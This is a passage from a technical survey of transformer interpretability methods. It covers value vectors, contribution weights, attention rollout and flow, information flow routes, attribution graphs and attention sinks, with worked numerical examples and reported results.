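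Raising a weight is also a different test from removing one. A model may depend on the weight a preposition already has and gain nothing from more. And since the bias acts on every head equally, improvements in some heads may be offset by disruption in others. Specific links can still be essential to an answer even if raising the weight on a whole class of words achieves nothing. The links from the last token to the subject, for example, proved essential when Geva and colleagues blocked them.

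## How value vectors change what a weight contributes

An attention head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and only the product reaches the rest of the model. If the vector is close to zero, even a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing. Conversely, in one of the models that Pruthi and colleagues trained to hide a reliance on pronouns, the value vectors for pronouns had become so long that a tiny weight was enough for them to contribute.

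A little algebra makes this easier to examine. Multiplying a head's weighted sum by its output matrix $W_O$ gives the same result as multiplying each value vector in the sum, so

$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, \tilde v_j, \qquad \tilde v_j = v_j W_O$$

Here $o_i$ is what the head adds to the residual stream of token $i$, and $\tilde v_j$ is the projected value vector of token $j$. The output is a sum with one vector per token. A token's contribution depends on its weight, the length of its vector, and whether that vector points the same way as the rest of the sum.

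### Multiplying the weight by the length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector, $\alpha_{ij}\|\tilde v_j\|$, instead of the weight alone. They tested this on BERT with 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. In an average head, the lengths $\|\tilde v_j\|$ had a standard deviation of 22% of their mean, so for most tokens the correction to the weight is modest.

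A token can receive a large weight and still contribute little if its value vector is short. Earlier studies had found that many heads in BERT give very large weights to separator tokens, which mark where a passage ends, although changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separators' value vectors tend to be shorter where their weights are larger. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and periods, and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This fits the idea that when a head finds nothing useful, it puts its weight on tokens that add little to its output, since the weights have to sum to 1. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their weights showed no such pattern.

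In a second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues used a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with either the largest weight or the longest weighted vector, then compared the pairs with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 using weights and 25.0 using weighted vector lengths, compared with 28.4 for fast_align, a dedicated alignment program. Agreement with a reference alignment makes a map plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful. Still, the result suggests that some of the apparent noise in attention maps comes from leaving out the vectors.

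Researchers still use this product. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) multiplies it by the effect of patching the head, so a token scores highly only if the head attending to it also affects the prediction.

### Taking direction into account

Lengths can't show cancellation. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions add up to almost nothing, yet each has a large length. Cunningham and Cirone therefore measure how far each weighted vector extends in the direction of the head's output, as a fraction of the output's length. They call this the contribution weight:

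$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. This gives the three factors on the right. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

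The contributions to one output always sum to 1, because the weighted vectors sum to the output itself:

$$\sum_j c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \frac{\langle o_i, o_i\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = 1$$

Unlike attention weights, these contributions can be negative, because the cosine is negative when the angle between a vector and the output is more than 90 degrees. The other contributions then add up to more than 1.

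Take the bottom row of the attention map in the first section, with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose that the projected value vectors are $(-0.1, 0)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$. The output is

$$0.7\,(-0.1, 0) + 0.2\,(2, 1) + 0.1\,(2, -1) = (0.53,\ 0.10)$$

and its squared length is $0.53^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.2909$. For token 1, the dot product is $0.53 \times (-0.07) = -0.0371$, and dividing by 0.2909 gives −0.13.

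| Token | Attention weight | Length relative to output | Cosine | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.19 | −0.98 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4.15 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 4.15 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Token 1 has 70% of the weight but slightly opposes the result. The weighted lengths of the three tokens are 0.07, 0.45 and 0.22. These also rank token 1 last, but they don't show that it opposes the result.

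Cunningham and Cirone define a second version for a whole layer, which compares each vector with the combined output of all heads. These contributions sum to 1 across all heads and tokens, so a head that adds little to the layer's output has a small total contribution, even though the attention weights in every head sum to 1.

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the cosine between a token's vector and the output averages about 0.01, so the vectors point against the output about as much as toward it. The attention weight alone explains 45% of the variance in contributions for tokens after the first, but only 8% for the first token. For the later tokens, multiplying the weight by the vector's relative length raises the share explained to 58%, while multiplying it by the cosine instead raises it to 83%, so direction matters more than length.

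On average, the first token in that model receives 0.708 of the weight but contributes only 0.142. In the smaller LLaMA-1B, the gap is narrower (0.632 against 0.243). Some caution is warranted with these averages because positive and negative contributions partly cancel in them, and because the published figures for the 3B and 8B models are identical to the third decimal, which may be a copying error.

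The formula also has weaknesses. If the vectors in a sum nearly cancel, the output is short and the contributions become very large. For example, equal weights on $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.9, 0)$ give contributions of 10 and −9. A vector at right angles to the output has a contribution of 0, even though removing it would change the output's direction.

### Zeroing a vector or blocking a link

A contribution describes a sum that the head has already computed. It does not alone determine how the output would change without the token, because that depends on how one removes the token. Setting token $j$'s value vector to zero changes the output by $-\alpha_j \tilde v_j$. Blocking attention to the token also increases all the other weights in the row.

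The exact effect of blocking comes from work on saving memory. While it generates text, a language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and this store (the KV cache) grows with the text. Several methods shrink it by deleting the tokens that matter least. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, give a short proof of what a deletion does. Without token $j$, the softmax divides every other weight by $1 - \alpha_j$, so the new output is $(o - \alpha_j \tilde v_j)/(1 - \alpha_j)$. Subtracting the old output leaves

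$$\Delta_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(o - \tilde v_j)$$

Goel and colleagues state this for the value vectors themselves, and Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, carry it through the output matrix, as here. In the worked example, the two ways of removing a token change the output by these lengths:

| Token | Attention weight | Change after zeroing its vector | Change after blocking the link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
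| 1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Blocking the link to token 1 changes the output from $(0.53, 0.10)$ to $(2.00, 0.33)$, which points in almost the same direction but is nearly four times as long. Token 1 contributes almost nothing itself, but the weight on it keeps the other two tokens' vectors small in the sum. So a head's output can depend heavily on the link to a token whose contribution is near zero. Ranking the three tokens by how much blocking each link changes the output gives the same order as ranking them by attention weight.

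*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues for zeroing a token's value vector to measure what the token supplies, because changing the token's input vector would also change its query and key, and therefore the attention weights.

The memory-saving methods also offer a practical test of whether value vectors matter. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, score tokens by the size of $\Delta_j$ and keep only 5% of the cache. They compare this with SnapKV, which scores tokens by attention weight alone. These are average scores on RULER, a set of long-text tasks, with inputs of 128,000 tokens:

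| Model | Full cache | 5% kept, weights only (SnapKV) | 5% kept, weights and values (DropKV) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 79.6 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 87.0 | 76.7 | 83.8 |
| Mistral-7B-512K | 89.0 | 77.7 | 85.4 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from two of the eleven tasks, both of which require finding a planted item in a long text. On one, the Qwen model scored 16.4 with weights alone and 81.6 with values included. On most of the other tasks, the two methods scored within a point or two of each other. Weights alone are therefore usually good enough for deciding which tokens to keep, but they are occasionally a very poor guide.

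### Testing contribution weights by removal

Cunningham and Cirone tested whether contribution weights identify the tokens a model relies on better than attention weights do. They used four models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B) and two collections of text: GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, and FineWeb-Edu, which consists of educational web pages. They compared four measures, each of which adds something to the one before:

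- the attention weight
- the weight times the length of the projected value vector
- the same product divided by the length of the layer's output
- the contribution weight, without its sign

They scored each token by averaging a measure over all positions that can attend to it. They then set the projected value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, so that later layers responded to the changes in earlier ones. Their version of comprehensiveness is the resulting rise in perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For sufficiency, they removed the lowest-scoring tokens instead.

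On GSM8K, contribution weights did best in both tests for every model and removal rate, and raw attention weights did worst. Adding direction gave the largest improvement. The order was mostly the same on FineWeb-Edu, except that attention behaved differently in DeepSeek-7B when few of the top tokens were removed. LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy on tasks such as yes-or-no questions at higher removal rates when contribution weights determined what was removed. Cunningham and Cirone publish comprehensiveness and sufficiency only as curves, so the order of the measures is clear but the size of the margins is not.

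A contribution weight measures how much of a layer's output one vector accounts for, and the intervention deletes that vector from the output, so it would be surprising if the measure did badly. The result is still informative, because perplexity depends on everything that later layers do with the change. However, an experiment that blocked links could favour attention weights, as the worked example suggests. The advantage of contribution weights also shrank when Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens across all layers at once instead of within each layer, and the results for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B became erratic.

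A more important restriction is that the main experiments never removed attention sinks, which Cunningham and Cirone identified as tokens that point in nearly the same direction as the start-of-text marker (a cosine above 0.95). They reasoned that sinks have no meaning of their own and that deleting them would unfairly disadvantage attention-based measures.

An appendix repeats the experiment with sinks included. Removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse immediately, whereas removing those with the highest contribution weights made them worse more gradually. Cunningham and Cirone interpret this as a sign that attention weights wrongly rank sinks as the most critical tokens. But under comprehensiveness, a measure scores better when removing its top-ranked tokens causes a larger loss. Attention weights did better here by that standard, because they ranked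 first the vectors that the models could not do without, while contribution weights ranked those vectors lower. Cunningham and Cirone also claim that sinks actively suppress information from other tokens, which likewise implies that models rely on sinks.

Removing just a few of the lowest-scoring tokens also made Qwen3-8B worse, because the model has several sinks and most of the measures gave some of them low scores. The evidence therefore favours contribution weights for finding which words supply content to a layer, but it doesn't support using them to decide which tokens a model can do without.

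### Different weights with the same output

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that for long texts, a head's output does not uniquely determine its attention weights, even when the value vectors are known. The paper calls such weights non-identifiable.

Suppose one changes each weight $\alpha_j$ in a row by some amount $\delta_j$. The output stays the same, and the row still sums to 1, if

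$$\sum_j \delta_j\, \tilde v_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

A head's value vectors have $d$ entries, and multiplying them by the output matrix cannot make them span more than $d$ dimensions. The condition on the left therefore gives at most $d$ independent equations, and the one on the right adds another. With $n$ tokens, there are $n$ amounts to choose, so there are at least $n - d - 1$ independent ways to change the row. For 1,000 tokens and $d = 128$, that is at least 871.

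The new weights must also stay positive. The softmax never produces a weight of exactly 0 for a token that the mask allows, so small enough changes always meet this requirement. The maximum size of the changes depends on the row. If one token has nearly all the weight, the other weights are already close to 0 and can barely decrease, so the possible changes may be very small.

In the three-token example, the weights can't change without changing the output, since $3 - 2 - 1 = 0$. They can if we add a fourth token with the vector $(2, 0)$, halfway between those of tokens 2 and 3. The weights $(0.7, 0.15, 0.05, 0.10)$ and $(0.7, 0.11, 0.01, 0.18)$ then both give the output $(0.53, 0.10)$. Contribution weights correctly divide up the sum for each set, but they don't remove the ambiguity, since token 4 contributes 0.36 with the first set and 0.66 with the second.

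This is a serious problem for anyone inferring the weights from the output, but a smaller one for anyone reading an attention map. Like the rival maps of 2019, the 871 directions describe rows that the model did not use, so they can't show that the actual row is an incorrect record of which vectors the head mixed. They do rule out a common kind of explanation, such as that the head produced this output because token 4 had a weight of 0.18 rather than 0.10. The head would have produced the same output either way.

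The head may also be unable to produce many of the alternative rows. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof treats the weights as free numbers, without accounting for how queries and keys generate them. If the keys stay fixed, a head with 128-entry queries has only 128 numbers to adjust for a row of 1,000 weights, so it could not produce most of the rows that the proof allows.

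Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting from each row of attention weights the part that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removes the large average weight on separator tokens, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that these tokens have short vectors. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared standard and effective attention on several language tasks and also found that effective attention puts less emphasis on separators. They recommend using effective attention to study what a transformer does.

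Effective attention has drawbacks. Its values can be negative and need not sum to 1, a problem Naim and Asher's variant avoids by keeping each row a probability distribution. It also makes no correction in short texts, even though the value vectors behind equal weights can still differ in length and direction. Brunner and colleagues found that effective and raw attention are identical in BERT for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens, because its value vectors have 64 entries.

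## Following influence through many layers

Contributions, like weights, describe one layer at a time. In the first layer they link two tokens, because each position holds only its own token's vector. In later layers they link positions that have already gathered information from other positions. If a head in layer 20 puts a weight of 0.7 on the position of "Paris", it takes 70% of its mix from what that position holds after 19 layers, which may have little to do with Paris.

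### What a position holds

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT, which has twelve layers. They computed how strongly each position's vector responds to small changes in each input token, and expressed each response as a share of the total. The position's own token had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, a different token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

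In late layers, the vector at a position usually still identifies its original word, although most of the influence on it comes from other words. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so the original word's 10.7% share is about six times an equal share. Brunner and colleagues could also recover 93% of the input tokens from the last layer's vectors with a simple learned transformation.

An example from *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023), a tool that draws a run of GPT-2 as a graph, shows how a position's content can change. Katz and Belinkov translate internal vectors into words by applying the model's output step to them early. For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", one value vector from the position of "Japan" already corresponded closely to "Tokyo". By the same translation, that layer's attention part raised the probability of "Tokyo" from under 1% to 25%. An attention map would show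 a link to "Japan", but not the earlier steps that had put information about its capital there.

A token can affect the output by routes that no single attention map shows. Its information can move to an intermediate position, stay in the residual stream there for several layers, and then move to another position. Feed-forward networks can transform the information along the way.

### Rollout and flow

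Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of combining the maps of all layers into one score per input token. Both start by averaging the heads of each layer into a single map $W$. They then account for the residual stream. If a layer adds $Wx$ to the vectors $x$ it started from, the result is $(W + I)x$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Halving this makes each row sum to 1 again:

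$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}W + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

For the three-token map in the first section, this gives

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.35 & 0.1 & 0.55 \end{bmatrix}$$

Attention rollout treats each number as the proportion of information that passes along an edge. It multiplies the numbers along a path, then adds up all the paths between two points. Suppose that two successive layers both have this map. Information from token 1 can then reach position 3 in three ways:

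| Path from token 1 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at position 1, then moves to 3 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Moves to position 2, then to 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Moves to position 3, then stays | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The products add up to about 0.58, so token 1's share of position 3 rises from 0.35 after one layer to 0.58 after two. Multiplying the layers' matrices does this calculation for every pair of tokens at once. If every layer has the same map, the share reaches 0.83 after four layers and 0.97 after eight. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so it contains only token 1, and each layer mixes more of it into the other positions.

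Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could pass from one token to one position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the three paths from token 1 can carry 0.35, 0.1 and 0.35, a total of 0.80. Tokens 2 and 3 have flows of 0.20 and 0.55. The flows add up to more than 1 because the method calculates each token's flow as if no other token used the pipes. In deeper networks many paths share pipes, so finding the maximum requires a standard but much slower algorithm.

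Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer without a causal mask. It had learned to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer, and computed the rank correlation between these effects and each score:

| Scores taken at | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
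| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Layer 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Layer 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw weights from the last layer were a poor guide, and both methods did much better. But raw weights from the first layer, where each position still represents its own word, did almost as well as rollout over all six layers. The gains also nearly disappeared on a larger sentiment model, where no method's correlation with gradients exceeded 0.14.

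*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that this evaluation compared rollout and flow only with raw attention, and did not use a benchmark where the important words are known independently of the model. The missing comparison with other methods is the more serious gap, because agreement with independently marked words would mainly show that the scores are plausible.

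### Rollout and flow in models that generate text

Abnar and Zuidema warned that a causal mask would bias both methods toward the first tokens, and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. Many people have since applied the methods to decoders without that correction. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, tested the uncorrected versions on 576 prompts with three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model. In each prompt they replaced 12 tokens, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's preference for its answer. They also tested a score of their own, which uses only the best path from a token to the answer. These are the average rank correlations with the measured effects:

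| Task | Best path | Rollout | Flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up one value in a list | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Looking up a value in two steps | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Recalling the first of two conflicting values | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Answering questions about Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

In 383 of the 384 prompts given to Qwen3 models, flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest, whatever they said. Jin and colleagues explain this by counting paths. With $L$ layers, the number of paths from position $s$ to position $t$ is

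$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

For two layers and a distance of two positions, this gives the three paths in the table above. For 28 layers, it gives 28 paths from the preceding token and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back. Each path may be weak, but any method that adds them all up will favour early tokens.

The best-path score uses a single path for each token instead of summing over all paths. It treats each number in $A$ as the conductance of a wire, so an edge of 0.01 has a resistance of 100, and finds the path with the lowest total resistance. In the two-layer example, the lowest resistances for tokens 1, 2 and 3 are 3.9, 11.7 and 3.6. Token 3 therefore ranks slightly ahead of token 1, whereas rollout gives token 1 nearly twice the share of token 3 (0.58 against 0.30).

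For the token that contained the answer, the best path almost always moved information only once, directly from the token's own position to the answer position. A much simpler score, the largest head-averaged weight from the answer position to a token in any layer, therefore also did well. It scored 0.03 to 0.20 below the best path but above rollout in all nine sets of prompts, so combining layers in the wrong way can be worse than not combining them.

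However, these tasks favour single jumps. Every answer was one token that the model could copy from a prompt of at most 307 tokens, and no model had more than 4 billion parameters. Questions that make the model build up an answer over several positions might give a different result.

### What rollout leaves out

Correcting for position would not make rollout a measure of reliance, because the only thing it takes from the model is the average attention weight. This leaves out a good deal:

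- **Value vectors.** A position with a large weight and a tiny vector counts as a major source.
- **Signs.** Every number in the calculation is zero or positive, so a token that opposes the result counts as supporting it.
- **Differences between heads.** If one head puts a weight of 0.9 on a token and another puts 0.1 on it, the average is 0.5, even if the output of one head is negligible.
- **Feed-forward networks.** They can amplify, transform or erase what attention delivered, but rollout passes it on unchanged.

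The equal split between attention and the residual stream is also a convention, since nothing in a transformer makes the two the same size. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) makes the general objection that attention-based methods such as rollout reveal internal routing but don't measure a token's influence on the prediction.

Accounting for one factor that attention weights leave out may not help much. When Jin and colleagues included the lengths of value vectors in their score, its correlation on the Wikipedia questions fell from 0.68 to 0.57 in the Qwen model and from 0.67 to 0.65 in the Llama model.

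### Tracing contributions back from the output

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, build a graph from the vectors that a model adds together instead of from its weights. Every token has two nodes per layer, one for its vector after the attention part and one for its vector after the feed-forward network. Each edge stands for one vector in the sum that produces a node: a weighted value vector from some head, a feed-forward output, or the residual stream. If $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$ is such a sum, the importance of $z_j$ is

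$$\text{importance}(z_j) = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\big(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1\big)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The closer a vector is to the sum, the more important it is.

The formula gives the three tokens in the worked example from the section on value vectors importance scores of 0, 0.8 and 0.2, leaving aside the residual stream and other heads. Their contribution weights were −0.13, 0.80 and 0.33. Token 2 is the main source by both measures, but the importance score is the same for a token that opposes the output as for one that adds nothing.

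The procedure for extracting the routes works backwards:

1. Start at the last token's final vector.
2. Keep every incoming edge whose importance is above a threshold $\tau$, which was between 0.01 and 0.04 in the experiments.
3. Repeat this from each node that those edges lead to, down to the input.

This needs only one run of the model. A batch of 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated method based on patching.

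Ferrando and Voita checked the results on GPT-2 Small, using tasks for which other researchers had already identified the important heads by patching. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes consisted largely of the known heads, plus several that appeared for almost every prompt. Those general heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for similar sentences with three different names. A head on a route may therefore do something the model needs for any sentence, rather than help it choose Mary over John.

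In Llama 2-7B, the method ranked heads that attend to the preceding token among the most important in their layers. It also showed that at the first period in a text, attention and feed-forward networks contributed almost nothing in most layers, so the vector passed through nearly unchanged. Rollout's fixed half-and-half split would assign half of that vector to attention at every layer, which is far too much in most of them.

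The pruning rule is weak because $\tau$ applies to an edge's share of the next node, not to its effect on the output, so the rule can keep an edge that dominates a node that hardly matters. Ferrando and Voita also compared their routes with known heads but did not remove edges to see what would change, so the edges in a route are best treated as candidates for ablation.

### Explaining why a model chose the wrong token

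Information flow routes explain how a final vector came about, but not why it favoured one next token over another. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, start from that choice. They take a model's first wrong token and an alternative that would have put it back on track, and explain the difference between their scores:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{right token})$$

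Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, distributes this difference backwards through the network. A vector $h$ receives the relevance $\sum_k h_k\, \partial \Delta\ell / \partial h_k$, with the gradient computed using modified rules at the non-linear steps. Positive relevance favours the wrong token and negative relevance favours the right one, so this graph keeps the signs that rollout discards.

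Tan and colleagues find the edges by tracing the relevance of one position to the positions in an earlier layer. They drop nodes with an absolute relevance below 0.01. Between each pair of layers, they keep the largest edges that together make up 85% of the relevance, then discard everything that no longer leads to the prediction.

They applied this to mistakes by small Qwen3 models on benchmarks for instruction following, agentic tasks, mathematics and programming. Only 17 to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, had a clear wrong token with a suitable alternative. Outside mathematics, the relevance of the input words alone suggested a cause for most of these failures. Usually the model had made too little use of a relevant word, such as "commas" in a request not to use any. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained even with the graph.

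In one case the graph did show more than the input scores. A prompt told Qwen3-0.6B to repeat a request and then suggest names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model should have written "<<" but wrote "First", a word from the instructions. The input scores showed evidence for both. In the graph, the relevance of "<<" jumped from 6.7 to 14.0 at layer 16, overtaking that of "First", but large increases at layers 18, 20 and 23 put "First" back ahead.

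Tan and colleagues tested the input scores by masking the highest-ranked words in 60 failures. On average, they had to mask 1.7 words before the model abandoned its wrong token, compared with 3.7 when they ranked words by an ordinary gradient. This is good evidence that the model relied on those words, although it may not have switched to the right token. The test doesn't cover the graph's edges, and Tan and colleagues report no experiment that cuts them. People also judged whether a graph "explained" a failure, and two annotators agreed on only 47 to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before they discussed their criteria. The explanation involving layer 16 is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it is faithful.

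### Why a head attends where it does

A graph can trace what moved along a link without explaining why the head attended there. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this gap in the attribution graphs developed at the AI company Anthropic. The nodes are features, which are learned components of a model's internal vectors that often correspond to a recognisable concept. The edges are the effects of one feature on another. To make those effects simple sums, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run.

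The graph therefore omits any influence a word has by changing the attention weights. When a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph showed almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word influenced the completion mainly by changing the attention weights.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap by breaking down the attention score. Apart from scaling, the score is a product of the vectors at the two positions, $s_{ij} = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. If each vector is a sum of features, with strengths $f_a$ and $g_b$ and directions $u_a$ and $u_b$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

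$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_a \sum_b f_a\, g_b\, \big(u_a^T W_{QK}\, u_b\big)$$

Further terms cover biases and whatever the features fail to capture. The largest terms show which property of the attending token matched which property of the attended one. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much of each edge passes through each head, to find which heads' scores to examine. This is hard when an edge spans many layers, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. They avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer.

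One prompt given to Claude 3.5 Haiku was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The older graph had a strong edge from "Sally" to the output, which showed little more than that the model copied the name. The new analysis found that the responsible heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. Other heads had earlier copied information from "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", which marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle, so the link from "Sally" to the output also depended on "Aunt".

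Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the aunt-or-uncle features of "Sally" in the keys of the selected heads only, leaving the value vectors unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads took over when the selected ones stopped attending. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to intervene on less than half as many.

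The reason for a link between two tokens can matter more than the link itself. For example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, information moves from "banana" to the colour word, but through different heads. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and others do so when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from one group to the other and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A map averaged over heads could show the same link between the colour and "banana" for both answers.

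So far this evidence consists of a few worked examples, and a head may do other things in other texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for investigating heads more broadly. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) also investigates heads, by identifying the small sets of directions that carry the signals a head responds to.

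Kamath and colleagues also explain attention scores rather than the weights themselves. A weight depends on all the scores in its row, so explaining why a head attended to one token may require explaining why it attended less to the others. Their method breaks down those other scores too, but someone has to look through them by hand to find the ones that mattered.

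## Attention sinks: large weights on tokens with little content

In most heads of a typical language model, the largest weights go to the first token, whatever that token is. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a measurement of LLaMA and other widely used models in which the first token often had the largest weight in 98% of heads.

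Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) called such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They came across them when they wanted a model to process endless text while storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it stored the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it stored the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020. The meaning of those four tokens can hardly have mattered, since they were thousands of tokens away from most of the words the model was predicting. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60.

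The effect of dropping the first tokens varied greatly between models. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon-7B.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the softmax. When a token is missing, the softmax enlarges the other weights in the row, just as it does when researchers block a link. Removing a sink that holds 99% of the weight makes the others 100 times as large. If this happens in most heads at once, later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training.

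### Measuring sinks

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measure sinks with a score for each token in each head. The sink score of token $k$ is the average weight it receives from all the tokens that can attend to it:

$$\text{sink}_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} \alpha_{ik}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. In the three-token map from the first section, the scores are 0.83, 0.20 and 0.10. Averaging removes most of the advantage that early tokens have in column totals, but not all of it. If every token in a 64-token text spread its weight equally, the first token would score 0.07 and the last 0.016.

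Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token scores above 0.3, and then report the share of such heads in a model. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. These are the shares for ordinary text, for random tokens, and for one token repeated throughout:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
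| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Sinks persist when the text is meaningless, so the text can't be the main reason for them. The last column contains zeros because Mistral and LLaMA use a token's position only when they compare queries with keys. If all tokens are identical, their vectors are identical, and the first one can't stand out. GPT-2 adds a different vector to each token for its position, so its first token remains distinctive. Training a model to act as a chat assistant changes the share little, from 99.0% to 98.9% in LLaMA3-8B.

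### Weight that has to go somewhere

The leading explanation is that a head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. Suppose a head connects verbs with their subjects. At most positions there is no verb, so the head affects the output least by putting its weight on a token whose value vector adds little to it. Xiao and colleagues argue that the first token easily becomes this token because every later token can attend to it.

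If this is right, a sink should move when the head has a better place for spare weight. Gu and colleagues tested this by training small models of about 60 million parameters from scratch, giving each head one extra learnable key and fixing its value vector at zero. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18% to 0%, while 73% now had one on the extra key. These models predicted text as well as models without the extra key. When they replaced the zero vector with a fixed vector of length 20, the sink moved back to the first token, so spare weight goes where it adds nothing to the head's output.

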